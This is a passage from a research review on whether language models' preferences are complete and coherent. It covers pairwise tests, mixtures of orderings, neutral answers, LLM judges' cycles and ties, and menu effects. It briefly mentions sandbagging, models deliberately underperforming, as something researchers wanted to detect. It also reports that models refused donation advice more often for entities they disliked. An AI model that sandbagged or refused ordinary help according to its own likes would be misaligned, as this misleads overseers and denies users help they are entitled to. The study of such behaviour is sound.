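| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made every size of GPT-5.4 more consistent but made GLM-4.5 less so. Size mattered less than *Utility Engineering* would suggest. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, at 60.0 percent, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not emerge with scale. They note, however, that developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

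The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Most pairs drawn from a long list of unrelated outcomes are easy to rank, and larger models may rank those more consistently. Neighbouring steps of a ladder differ only slightly, so comparisons near the point where a model switches from one option to the other are hard.

### What a fall in the win rate means

How serious a reversal is depends on the rest of the curve. Here are four curves that a model might produce.

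| Win rates from the worst step to the best | Result | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Pass | A clear preference at every step |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | Pass | Three steps are incomparable with the outside statement, and the model always names the first option |
| 0, 0, 0.55, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1 | Fail | Three steps are incomparable with the outside statement, and the model picks at random |
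| 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | Fail | A cycle of strict preferences, or an arbitrary pick that depends on the wording |

The second and third curves come from agents with the same incomplete preferences, but only one passes. The strict measure doesn't allow for noise, so a drop of one trial in 20 counts as a reversal. If the model chose at random with even odds in every trial at three neighbouring steps, its win rates would fall at least once about 76 percent of the time.

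In the last curve, the model picks the third step over the outside statement and the outside statement over the fourth step. If both answers reflect strict preferences, and the model prefers the fourth step to the third, its preferences form a cycle, which is incoherent whether or not they are complete. But if the model finds both options acceptable, a slight difference in wording between the two steps could change its answer, even when the options are presented in both orders. Researchers could test this by rephrasing each step without making it better or worse, which should not change an answer that reflects a real preference.

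Ajayi and colleagues ran all their trials at temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable answer and so nearly always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Most reversals are therefore probably not due to sampling noise, and the 20 trials carry little more information than two, one for each order. But temperature 0 also hides how strongly a model leans toward an option. Ajayi and colleagues describe the models as committing decisively because their win rates were near 0 or 1, but a model that puts only 51 percent of its probability on one option would also pick it nearly every time.

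They also used two more lenient measures. The first is how closely the best-fitting curve that never falls matches the actual win rates, and this fit was good, with an average R² of 0.93. The second is a test for an upward trend in the individual trials, which found one in 77 percent of the curves. However, this test treats the trials as independent, so near-identical repeats make it too likely to find a trend. Both measures suggest that the models' win rates usually rise along a ladder, with some reversals. If reversals were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps up a ladder, a pass rate of 59.5 percent would correspond to a reversal at about one step in twelve.

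The strict scores are also hard to compare between models. The lowest, 10.1 percent, belongs to a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pre-trained, even though its R² of 0.96 is the second highest. The researchers scored this model by its log-probabilities instead of its written answers, so its win rates probably include many tiny falls that counting answers would have hidden. Opus 4.6 has an advantage on the strict test because a flat curve passes even when the improvements make no difference to the answer. Its win rates hardly changed from the bottom of the ladders to the top, and the trend test found a rise in only about 60 percent of its curves. Its overall score doesn't show whether it found the outside statements much better or much worse than every step, or was unable to rank them.

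Reversals were most common in ladders about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that this pattern rules out general imprecision and reflects disagreement in the models' training data. Their explanation is plausible, but religion has only one ladder and personal freedom has three, so a few badly worded steps could account for much of the pattern.

### More than one ordering

Chawla and colleagues tested whether any single ordering could explain a model's answers. They had seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, compare every pair of items within four lists of 50. Depending on the list, the models had to pick the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice to a runaway car, the larger city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders, with four prompts and with random letters as labels.

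The test has four steps:

1. Rank the items by their average win rate.
2. Find the non-decreasing curve that best predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their averages.
3. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from this curve.
4. Compare how far the real and simulated answers fall short of strong stochastic transitivity.

In nearly every case, the real answers fell short by more than the simulated ones. This was also true when Chawla and colleagues analysed each combination of prompt and order separately, so position bias and wording cannot explain all of the difference. The typical extra shortfall per triple varied widely. It was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

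This is good evidence against a model that gives each item one score with the same independent noise. It is weaker evidence against the model in *Utility Engineering*, which lets the noise differ between outcomes and can therefore violate strong stochastic transitivity. It doesn't show that the preferences are incoherent either, because random picks between incomparable options can violate the same condition. Some violations are more serious. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If each answer is the one the model usually gives, no single set of scores can reproduce all three, however much noise each person's score has.

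Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five orderings. They assume that the language model draws one of these orderings each time it answers. With some probability it then ignores the ordering and picks either option with equal probability, and otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry rule. Their count of orderings weights each one by how often the language model uses it, so two orderings used equally often count as 2, and a second ordering that is hardly ever used adds little.

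| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

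*The fitting procedure did not converge well.

The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. The exact number of orderings is less certain, and estimates near five are doubtful, because the method worked well on simulated data with up to four orderings but less well with five.

Several orderings cannot fully explain the earlier test's rejections either. Gemma 4 31B has one ordering for three of the four tasks, yet the test rejected a single ordering with identical noise for those tasks too. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise, which affects similar items in the same way, could look like extra orderings. Incomparability could have the same effect. Their model allows for random answers, but within each ordering these are equally likely for every pair. An agent with incomplete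 preferences picks at random only between options it cannot rank, and the fitting procedure may add orderings to account for this.

The factual tasks make it harder to interpret the orderings as values. City populations have a correct ranking that doesn't depend on values, but four of the seven models still appeared to have two or more orderings of cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver 41st in the ordering it used most, but third in two others that it used a combined 41 percent of the time. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", meaning that the model makes persistent mistakes about particular items instead of being slightly unsure about all of them.

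Similar confusion could produce several orderings of moral dilemmas. Orderings are easiest to interpret as values when they follow a recognisable principle, as in the human answers Chawla and colleagues analysed. The main human ordering, with a weight of 59 percent, favours sparing children and pregnant women, while another, with 26 percent, favours sparing doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the first of these, but neither of Gemma 3 12B's main orderings follows a clear principle. One favours saving a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a pushchair. We would need evidence from outside the fitted orderings, such as the reasons the model gives for its answers, before describing such a model as having plural values.

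### Orderings that appear only in the average

A more recent test found little support for mixtures. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. They wrote six sets of questions, with violations of decreasing severity, and asked each set in both orders. This gave 60 sets of answers, each covering all 21 pairs of principles. They read the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its reply instead of sampling answers.

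They tested each set against three standards:

- In 60 percent of the sets, one ranking agreed with the more likely answer to every question. If the answers had been independent coin tosses, this would have happened about once in 400 sets.
- In 13 percent, the model also gave every one of those answers a probability of at least 90 percent. Six of these eight sets came from GPT-5.2.
- In 22 percent, some mixture of rankings could reproduce the probabilities.

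The figure for mixtures is low partly because the test is strict. The probabilities contain no sampling error, and the test allows for no other error, so even the smallest violation in any group of principles counts as a failure. A coherent assistant can also fail the mixture condition by leaning slightly towards the first option when it accepts both. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, so they did not average out this bias.

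Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 cases. When Grok judged one set of questions, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least serious. This might happen with a coherent model that could not rank the principles, or with a model that had no stable view of them.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve of its sets, four of the five models now fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four placed physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. Gemini's average fitted a mixture, although none of its twelve sets did.

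Averaging tends to have this effect because it pulls conflicting answers towards 50 percent, where the mixture condition is easy to satisfy. Mazeika and colleagues average over orders before they fit their scores, and the mixture model of Chawla and colleagues pools answers across prompts and orders because it has no term for either. The orderings in both studies may therefore describe how a model answers on average but not how it answers any particular version of the question.

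Wasson and colleagues collected their data between January and April 2026 with reasoning turned off. They could not include Claude because Anthropic does not provide the probabilities they needed. The newest models in any of these tests of ordering come from the first half of 2026. Because reasoning affected GPT-5.4 and GLM-4.5 so differently, it would be risky to assume that the results hold for later models.

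### Whether stated preferences predict behavior

If a fitted ordering describes more than answers to forced questions, it should also predict what a model does elsewhere. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, tested this with five unnamed models from two companies. They asked each model which it preferred in every pair from a list of 72 possible donation recipients. They also had the models rank 36 of the recipients in a single answer. These rankings agreed closely with those from the pairwise choices, with rank correlations of 0.91 or 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

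This is evidence of a stable overall ranking, but not of a complete one. Both methods require the model to put every entity above or below every other, even if it has no preference. A correlation over the whole list can also be high when many neighbouring entities are incomparable, because it depends mostly on entities that are far apart.

Slama and colleagues then looked at three kinds of behavior in separate conversations:

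- **Advice.** When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models recommended the ones they preferred, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. Preferences also predicted how the models would divide $100,000, though slightly less well.
- **Refusals.** All five models refused to give donation advice more often when the question involved entities they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.
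- **Performance.** The models answered reading questions after a user said that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9 to 89.5 percent.

The result for advice is the strongest but also the least surprising, because asking a model which entity a user should donate to is very similar to asking which it prefers. Comparing advice and preferences on individual pairs would be more informative. A model that always prefers one entity to another should always favour that entity in its advice, but if its preference answers are split, its advice might be split too or might consistently favour either one. The published correlations compare whole rankings, so they do not show how advice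 relates to preferences on individual pairs.

Refusals were especially common when the model ranked both entities low, which suggests reluctance to recommend either one rather than indecision. The reasons models gave for refusing also varied with their preferences. Three models almost always called the donation a personal decision when refusing a question about a favoured entity, but did so only 51 to 61 percent of the time for their least favoured entities.

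Slama and colleagues found no effect of the models' preferences on how well they did on harder tasks that required using tools or solving cybersecurity challenges. They tested only ten entities per model on these tasks, so they could have missed a small effect. They were interested in performance because models might sandbag, or deliberately do worse than they can, but they did not measure sandbagging. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model would pursue its preferences by planning.

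Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested more directly whether preferences affect effort. They fitted a separate utility to each of seven models' choices in four areas, such as lives saved in different countries, and these utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The sponsor would fund an outcome the model ranked high if one piece won, and an outcome it ranked low if the other did. Other language models judged the pieces without knowing which outcome each piece would fund.

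The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, no better than chance. The models could have done better, since the work they produced when told directly to try hard won 77 percent of the time. They also wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, and that work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against work with no such consequence. An outcome could therefore affect the quality of the work, but the models' own rankings did not predict when it would.

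A model's rankings may be complete and coherent even if they don't affect how hard it works. A person with firm views about charities might do equally good work for any of them, and developers train models to be helpful whatever the task. This finding matters more for claims that a utility function fitted to the rankings reveals the model's goals. The fitted weights can also change between two tasks that both involve choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment when answering standard preference questions than when playing strategic games.

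## Ties, abstentions and "it depends" in model comparisons

Some researchers allow models to give a neutral answer, such as "equal", "it depends" or "flip a coin", as well as "A" or "B". This lets a model avoid an arbitrary pick, but it is then unclear how to score a neutral answer and whether it reflects the model's preferences at all.

### How neutral answers change a ranking

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared what 24 language models say they value with how they choose in specific situations in *Mind the Gap*. The 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, came from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked the models which of two values should take priority when they conflict. To measure revealed preferences, they had the models choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, and counted each choice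 as a win for the values behind the chosen action. They then ranked the values by each measure and calculated the correlation between the rankings.

The forced version required the models to pick a side, while the expanded version also let them answer that the two were equal, or that it depended or they could not decide. These neutral answers made up 48.2 to 100 percent of responses for stated values, depending on the model. Qwen 3 8B mostly answered "depends", while Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models largely kept picking a side, but versions of Mistral 3 8B gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas.

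The correlation between stated and revealed rankings depended on where the neutral answers were available.

| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

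The effect of capability also depended on the format. Among 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models had clearly higher correlations in the second format, but not in the first or third. Someone who used only the second format might conclude that models act more in line with their stated values as they improve.

### What happens when neutral answers are dropped

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings because keeping them would create too many ties. Suppose the medical assistant compares its three treatments in pairs. It prefers A+ to A but answers "neither" when B is compared with A+ or A. Dropping the neutral answers leaves only the comparison between A+ and A, so any position for B in the ranking is arbitrary.

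Dropping neutral answers can also put the wrong value first. A value that wins one comparison and draws fourteen then has a win rate of 100 percent, so it outranks a value that wins fourteen and loses one. If most answers are neutral, there may also be too few decisive ones left to rank all the values. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and connecting them all takes at least 15 decisive pairs, but a model that is neutral on 90 percent of the pairs leaves only 12.

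A model that answered "depends" to every question about values and every dilemma would be consistent, but it would have no rankings to correlate. The collapse in the third format is therefore not evidence that the models act against their stated values.

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the higher correlation in the second format to the removal of weak comparisons. We would expect this if some of the values are incomparable for the model, because its forced picks between them would vary with the wording and add noise to the ranking. But the higher correlation describes only the comparisons where the model took a side, and it does not show that the model has a complete ranking of the 16 values that also guides its actions.

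Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking and told it to follow the higher-ranked value in every conflict. This often made the correlation worse, consistently so for Claude models. They suggest that the instruction interferes with the models' existing tendencies, and note that similar instructions work better with three values than with sixteen. Another possible reason is that the ranking put values in a strict order even where the model had declined to choose between them.

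"It depends" is often the right answer to a question about abstract values. An agent that could rank every possible pair of actions might still give this answer when comparing truthfulness with privacy, because a small breach of privacy may be better than a serious lie, and a white lie better than a serious breach. A neutral answer to a dilemma is better evidence of incomplete preferences, since the dilemma specifies the circumstances. But an answer of "equal" may not mean that the options are exactly equal, which a small improvement test could check.

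### Choosing who gets a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a single available kidney. The patients differed in characteristics such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin, and they expressed it less often than people did.

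The results may differ from the other study's because the questions differ. A coin flip still decides who gets the kidney, while "it depends" postpones the decision. The kidney questions also give specific facts about both patients, so a model has less reason to ask for more information. The models differed too, so the two results do not show which of these mattered most.

In a version that required a choice between the patients in each of 14 pairs, about 17 percent of people's answers differed from the most common choice. Across 60 runs of each model, the figure was between 0.2 and 6.2 percent. Dickerson and colleagues see the models' lower figures as a failure to represent reasonable disagreement. The concern is fair if a hospital would treat the model's answer as authoritative, but the figures do not show whether people or models are more indecisive. Each person could have had a firm view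 and disagreed with the others, while repeated runs of one model are more like asking one person many times. A model could also be unable to rank two patients and still name the same one every time.

### Preferences the model is told about

An assistant may also need to recognise when someone else's preferences do not settle a question. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. The test questions are about what follows from a stated set of preferences, so they have correct answers and do not measure what the models themselves prefer.

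In one task, the models saw a person's ranking of 50 items and had to say which of two bundles the person would prefer. Suppose someone ranks pizza first, then sushi, burgers and soup. They should prefer pizza and burgers to sushi and soup, because each item in the first bundle can be matched with a worse one in the second. But the ranking does not determine whether they prefer pizza and soup to sushi and burgers. The answer depends on how much better pizza is than sushi and how much better burgers are than soup.

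When one bundle was better item by item, the models were almost always right. When neither was, the correct answer was that the question could not be decided, and the models gave it in only 0 to 20 percent of cases. They nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked single item, even when the other bundle contained more than 20 items. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption, and no model scored above 23 percent even when answers that did mention it were counted as correct. Hosseini and colleagues found the same pattern when they described the ranking in ordinary sentences. When the models could write and run code, they wrote the same assumption into their programs.

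However, the models sometimes recognized indeterminacy. In another task, they received between 50 and 150 statements of the form "x is preferred to y" about 100 items and had to determine whether the person preferred one item to another. The correct answer was yes if a chain of statements led from the first item to the second. If no chain connected them in either direction, the statements left the pair unranked.

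| Model | Unranked pairs, open question | Unranked pairs, with "not enough information" | Ranked pairs, open question | Ranked pairs, with "not enough information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

These figures are for the hardest version, which has 150 statements and a chain of nine items for each ranked pair. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS did very well on the unranked pairs, but they also called most of the ranked pairs undecidable because they stopped searching before they found the chain. Claude found every chain when it had to answer freely, but it chose the neutral answer for two thirds of the same pairs when the prompt offered one. Gemini was the only model that benefited from the neutral answer without overusing it. A high rate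 of neutral answers is therefore a sign of good judgment only if the model also gives a definite answer when it has enough information.

Without a neutral answer, GPT-5.2 mostly said "yes" in cases where it had answered "uncertain". Hosseini and colleagues asked whether an item was among a person's top choices when it was tied for the last place among them. GPT-5.2 answered "uncertain" 63 percent of the time and "yes" otherwise. When it had to list the top choices first and then answer only "yes" or "no", it said "yes" 90 percent of the time. Someone who saw only the second result would think the model was nearly sure.

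In all these tasks, "undecidable" means that the model has not been told enough. The person may have a complete ranking of the bundles, but the question leaves it out. An assistant should then ask for it, whereas asking would not help if the person could not compare the bundles. In both cases, an assistant that silently assumes a ranking would act on a preference the person never expressed.

### Cycles in the verdicts of model judges

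Developers often use language models to judge which of two texts is better. If a model's verdicts are meant to reflect a single ranking by quality, any cycle among them means at least one is wrong, so researchers use the rate of cycles to measure reliability.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles, with only "A" or "B" as possible answers. Between 0.8 and 4.1 percent of triples formed a cycle, depending on the judge and the quality it assessed, such as fluency or relevance. Random answers would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples. But between 33 and 67 percent of the articles had at least one cycle, because each article's eight summaries form 56 triples. Even a rate of 0.8 percent amounts to nearly one cycle for every two articles.

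The average also hides some very bad cases. On one article, 30.4 percent of the triples that Mistral Small judged for coherence formed cycles, which is 17 out of 56. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a measure that puts this in context. The coefficient of consistency is

ζ = 1 − T / T_max,

where T is the number of cycles of three and T_max is the largest number possible. With eight summaries, T_max is 20, so the judge came close to being as inconsistent as it could be, with a coefficient of 0.15.

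Cycle rates from different studies may not be directly comparable. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, report rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash when judging long answers to questions. They appear to count only triples where the first two verdicts form a chain, such as x over y and y over z. Every cycle contains such a chain, but only about a third of consistent triples do, because the middle-ranked option has to be the one that appears in both of the first two comparisons. If they did count this way, the rates correspond to about 1.6, 4.4 and 5.7 percent of all triples, close to what Gupta and Kumar found.

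A judge whose preferences contain no cycles can still be unreliable. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge could pick a random ranking at the start of each run and follow it perfectly, so that it never produced a cycle but its rankings varied between runs. An agent with several orderings would behave the same way if it settled on one of them for each run. When the researchers had three models prioritise homeless households and emergency patients, Llama was the most consistent within a run and Qwen the most stable between runs.

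### When a tie counts as an error

Many judges can also return a tie. Researchers commonly ask for each verdict twice, swapping the order of the texts, and record a tie if the two verdicts conflict. A recorded tie can therefore mean that the judge rated the texts equally good, could not compare them, or favoured whichever came first.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts two kinds of transitivity violation. The first covers cycles and cases where x beats y and y beats z, but x does not beat z. The second covers cases where x ties with y and y ties with z, but x and z do not tie.

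The assistant's preferences fit the second pattern. It has no preference between A+ and B or between B and A, but it prefers A+ to A. If it reports this accurately, a researcher records two ties and a win, and TrustJudge counts an error because its definition treats a tie as equality and so requires ties to be transitive. These ties reflect incomparability, which is not transitive.

Brocai and Becker (2026) state in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that ties drive 85 to 90 percent of transitivity violations, a figure they attribute to the 2026 conference version of TrustJudge. The text of the 2025 version says only that "most" inconsistencies come from ties, and a chart gives the breakdown. Brocai and Becker also made their own measurements, using six small models to compare school texts by readability and student essays by quality.

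| Verdicts on three texts | Can coherent incomplete preferences produce it? | Share of triples |
|---|---|---|
| x beats y, y beats z, z beats x | No | 0% |
| x beats y, y beats z, x ties with z | No | 0 to 4.9% |
| x ties with y, y ties with z, x beats z | Yes | 3.6 to 29.3% |

All the violations they found involved at least one tie, and most were of a kind that coherent preferences allow. An agent that accurately reports incomplete preferences cannot produce the second pattern, because its strict preferences are still transitive. Combining all three rows into one error rate makes some judges' verdicts look far less coherent than they are.

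These judges may still have complete preferences. Brocai and Becker suggest, more simply, that the judge has one quality score for each text and records a tie when two scores are too close to separate. The gap between x and z may be large enough to notice even when the gaps between x and y and between y and z are not. Their data support this, since judges reversed their verdicts mostly on texts that people had rated as similar. Gemma 3 4B chose the same readability winner in both orders for 9 percent of the closest pairs, compared with 46 percent of the most distant ones.

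Adding B+ can distinguish between the two explanations. For text, A could be a detailed summary and B a short one, with A+ and B+ the same summaries after an error is corrected. If a judge prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but reliably ties A+ with B and B+ with A, a single score with a fixed threshold cannot explain its verdicts. Similarly, a single range of utility for each treatment could not represent the assistant's preferences.

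### Breaking the ties

TrustJudge reduces violations by replacing most ties with a winner. One of its methods adds the probabilities the judge gives each verdict in the two orders. Suppose that when A+ comes first, the judge gives A+ 60 percent, B 30 percent and a tie 10 percent. When B comes first, it gives B 55 percent, A+ 35 percent and a tie 10 percent. The usual method records a tie because the verdicts conflict. TrustJudge adds 60 and 35 for A+, and 30 and 55 for B, so A+ wins by 95 to 85.

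With GPT-4o as the judge, this cut the share of five-text sets with a violation from 24.3 to 6.0 percent. The starting rate is high partly because each set contains ten triples, and a violation in any one of them counts. TrustJudge's verdicts also matched the reference verdicts more often, with gains of 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points across the four main judges. This suggests that many of the ties came from position bias that hid a weak but real preference.

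This does not mean that every tie should be removed. The assistant could eliminate its own violations by always ranking B above A+ and A+ above A. Its verdicts would then be transitive, but of its three reported preferences, only the one for A+ over A would be accurate. Wang and colleagues let users set a tolerance so that small differences in probability still count as ties. A wider tolerance would keep more of the assistant's ties, but one cannot tell from near-even probabilities whether the judge considers two texts equal or incomparable.

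If the aim is to rank texts as people would, violations may not matter much. Brocai and Becker found that a judge's consistency on distant pairs correlated strongly (0.90) with how well its ranking matched the human one. The correlation with its overall rate of violations was weaker and not statistically significant, although they had only 12 data points. Gemma 3 4B had by far the most violations, yet its rankings matched the human ones about as well as those of GPT-5.4 Nano.

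### Uncertain scores

Gupta and Kumar express a judge's uncertainty as a set of plausible human scores. The judge scores a summary from 1 to 5, and a method called conformal prediction turns that score into the set.

1. Collect summaries that both the judge and people have scored, and calculate how far apart the two scores are for each.
2. Find a margin large enough to cover the required share of these errors. With 120 summaries and a target of 90 percent, the margin is the 109th smallest error.
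3. For a new summary, include every score within that margin of the judge's score. If the margin is 1 and the judge gives a 4, the set is {3, 4, 5}.

If the new summaries resemble the old ones, the set contains the human score at least 90 percent of the time on average, but this rate is not guaranteed for each summary separately. Sets can meet the guarantee while ruling out almost no scores. On average, they contained about three of the five scores for relevance and nearly all five for fluency and factual consistency.

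The size of the set is a doubtful sign of how hard a particular summary is to judge, although Gupta and Kumar treat it as one. The margin is the same for every summary that a judge scores on a given criterion, so the size depends only on the score. With a margin of 1, a summary scoring 3 always gets three possible scores, and one scoring 5 always gets two. Judges that give similar scores will also produce sets of similar sizes, whether or not the summary is difficult. Larger sets went with larger errors across all the data (correlation 0.58), but within individual criteria the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.34. The sets are more useful for showing which criteria a judge handles badly.

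A set of scores also looks somewhat like a set of utilities, but it means something different. The set {3, 4, 5} contains three guesses about one number, and asking the human raters would show which is right. The assistant's two utilities are not guesses, because it knows exactly how many years each treatment adds and at what quality, and still cannot rank A+ against B.

A judge can clearly prefer one summary to another even when their sets of possible scores overlap. For example, a judge may be unsure whether a summary deserves a 3 or a 5 but certain that correcting an error would improve it. A researcher who treated the overlap between the two versions' scores as incomparability would miss this preference.

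### Preference or habit

Developers train models to be balanced on contested questions, so a model might answer "it depends" whenever a question sounds moral. Mahajan and colleagues describe neutral answers as a sign of indeterminate preferences, but did not test whether the models were hedging. Their results give some support to both explanations. Dropping the neutral answers improved the match with forced choices in the dilemmas, which suggests that some models gave neutral answers mainly where their preferences were weak or absent. A model that gives neutral answers to nearly every dilemma is more likely to be hedging out of habit, since some of the 3,000 dilemmas should be easier than others.

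Dickerson and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions made models express more indecision, though not always in the cases where people were undecided. The rate of neutral answers is evidently easy to change, and on its own it is weak evidence of whether a model can rank the options.

A model that hedges and a model that cannot compare two options will both stay neutral after a small change, so the small improvement test cannot distinguish them. Larger changes are more informative. If the assistant's neutral answers about B reflect its preferences, they should stop once the treatment at 70 percent quality adds less than about 19.3 years or more than 24.8, and it should never be neutral between A+ and A. An assistant that hedges out of habit would stay neutral well beyond those limits, or even when one option is better in every respect.

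A researcher can also ask the same questions again without the neutral answer. If a model said "it depends" but then picks the same option in both orders and under several wordings, it probably had a preference that it did not report. If its picks change with the order, the neutral answer was probably accurate. Stable picks are weaker evidence than changing ones, because a model may use the same arbitrary rule whenever it cannot rank the options. The models that Hosseini and colleagues tested did this by always choosing the bundle with the best single item.

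## How model choices change when options are added

Most of these tests offer a model two options at a time, so they cannot detect violations of contraction. Several recent studies have given models longer menus, but they mostly measure how a model's probabilities change as the menu grows. Such a change does not always mean that the model's choices are incoherent.

### Luce's rule, independence and regularity

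In 1959, R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule that extends choice rates from pairs to larger menus. Each option i has a fixed positive strength vᵢ, and the chance of picking it from a menu S is its share of the total strength:

P(i from S) = vᵢ / (sum of vⱼ over all j in S).

Under Luce's rule, if x has a strength of 2 and y and z each have a strength of 1, the agent picks x two thirds of the time when choosing between x and y, and half the time when choosing from all three. For pairs, the rule is the same as the Bradley–Terry model, with option i's strength, vᵢ, equal to e raised to the power of its score.

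Luce's rule implies **independence of irrelevant alternatives**, which means that the odds between two options don't depend on the rest of the menu. In the example, x is twice as likely as y on both menus. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) notes that contraction sometimes goes by the same name. But contraction concerns which options are acceptable, while Luce's condition concerns how often the agent picks each one. "Independence" below means Luce's condition.

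**Regularity** is the weaker requirement that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing another. In symbols, if S ⊆ T and x is in S, then P(x from T) ≤ P(x from S).

Adding a duplicate option shows how the two conditions differ. Suppose an assistant uses u₁ for half of its choices and u₂ for the other half, so it picks A and B equally often. A second manufacturer then starts selling treatment A under another name, A′.

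| Menu and rule | A | A′ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 50% | – | 50% |
| {A, A′, B}, using each utility half the time | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| {A, A′, B}, under Luce's rule | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When the assistant uses u₁, A and A′ tie for best, so it picks each in half of those cases. The odds of A against B therefore fall from 1:1 to 1:2, which violates independence. The assistant's choices are still coherent, because every pick is best under one of its utilities. Under Luce's rule, adding a second brand name raises the treatment's total share from a half to two thirds, which is a stranger result. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this problem in a 1960 review of Luce's book.

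The assistant does satisfy regularity, since A becomes less likely and B stays the same. So does any agent that draws from a fixed mixture of orderings, because an option ranked first on a large menu is also ranked first on any smaller menu that includes it. Longer menus can therefore further test the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted to pairs, since no fixed mixture can explain an option becoming more likely when the menu grows.

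An assistant can even violate regularity without being incoherent. People often pick an option more when the menu also includes a decoy, which is worse than that option in every respect but better than its rival in at least one. Joel Huber and colleagues described this attraction effect in 1982. The assistant's treatments fit this pattern, since A is worse than A+ on both utilities but better than B on u₁. Suppose the assistant picks A+ from {A+, B} half the time, but picks it 70 percent of the time when A is added. This violates regularity, but A+ and B are acceptable on both menus and the assistant never picks anything else.

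*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) attributes the effect to changes in rank. Without the decoy, A+ and B each rank first on one utility and second on the other. Adding the decoy leaves A+'s ranks unchanged but drops B from second to third on one utility. An agent that settles hard cases by adding up ranks would then pick A+.

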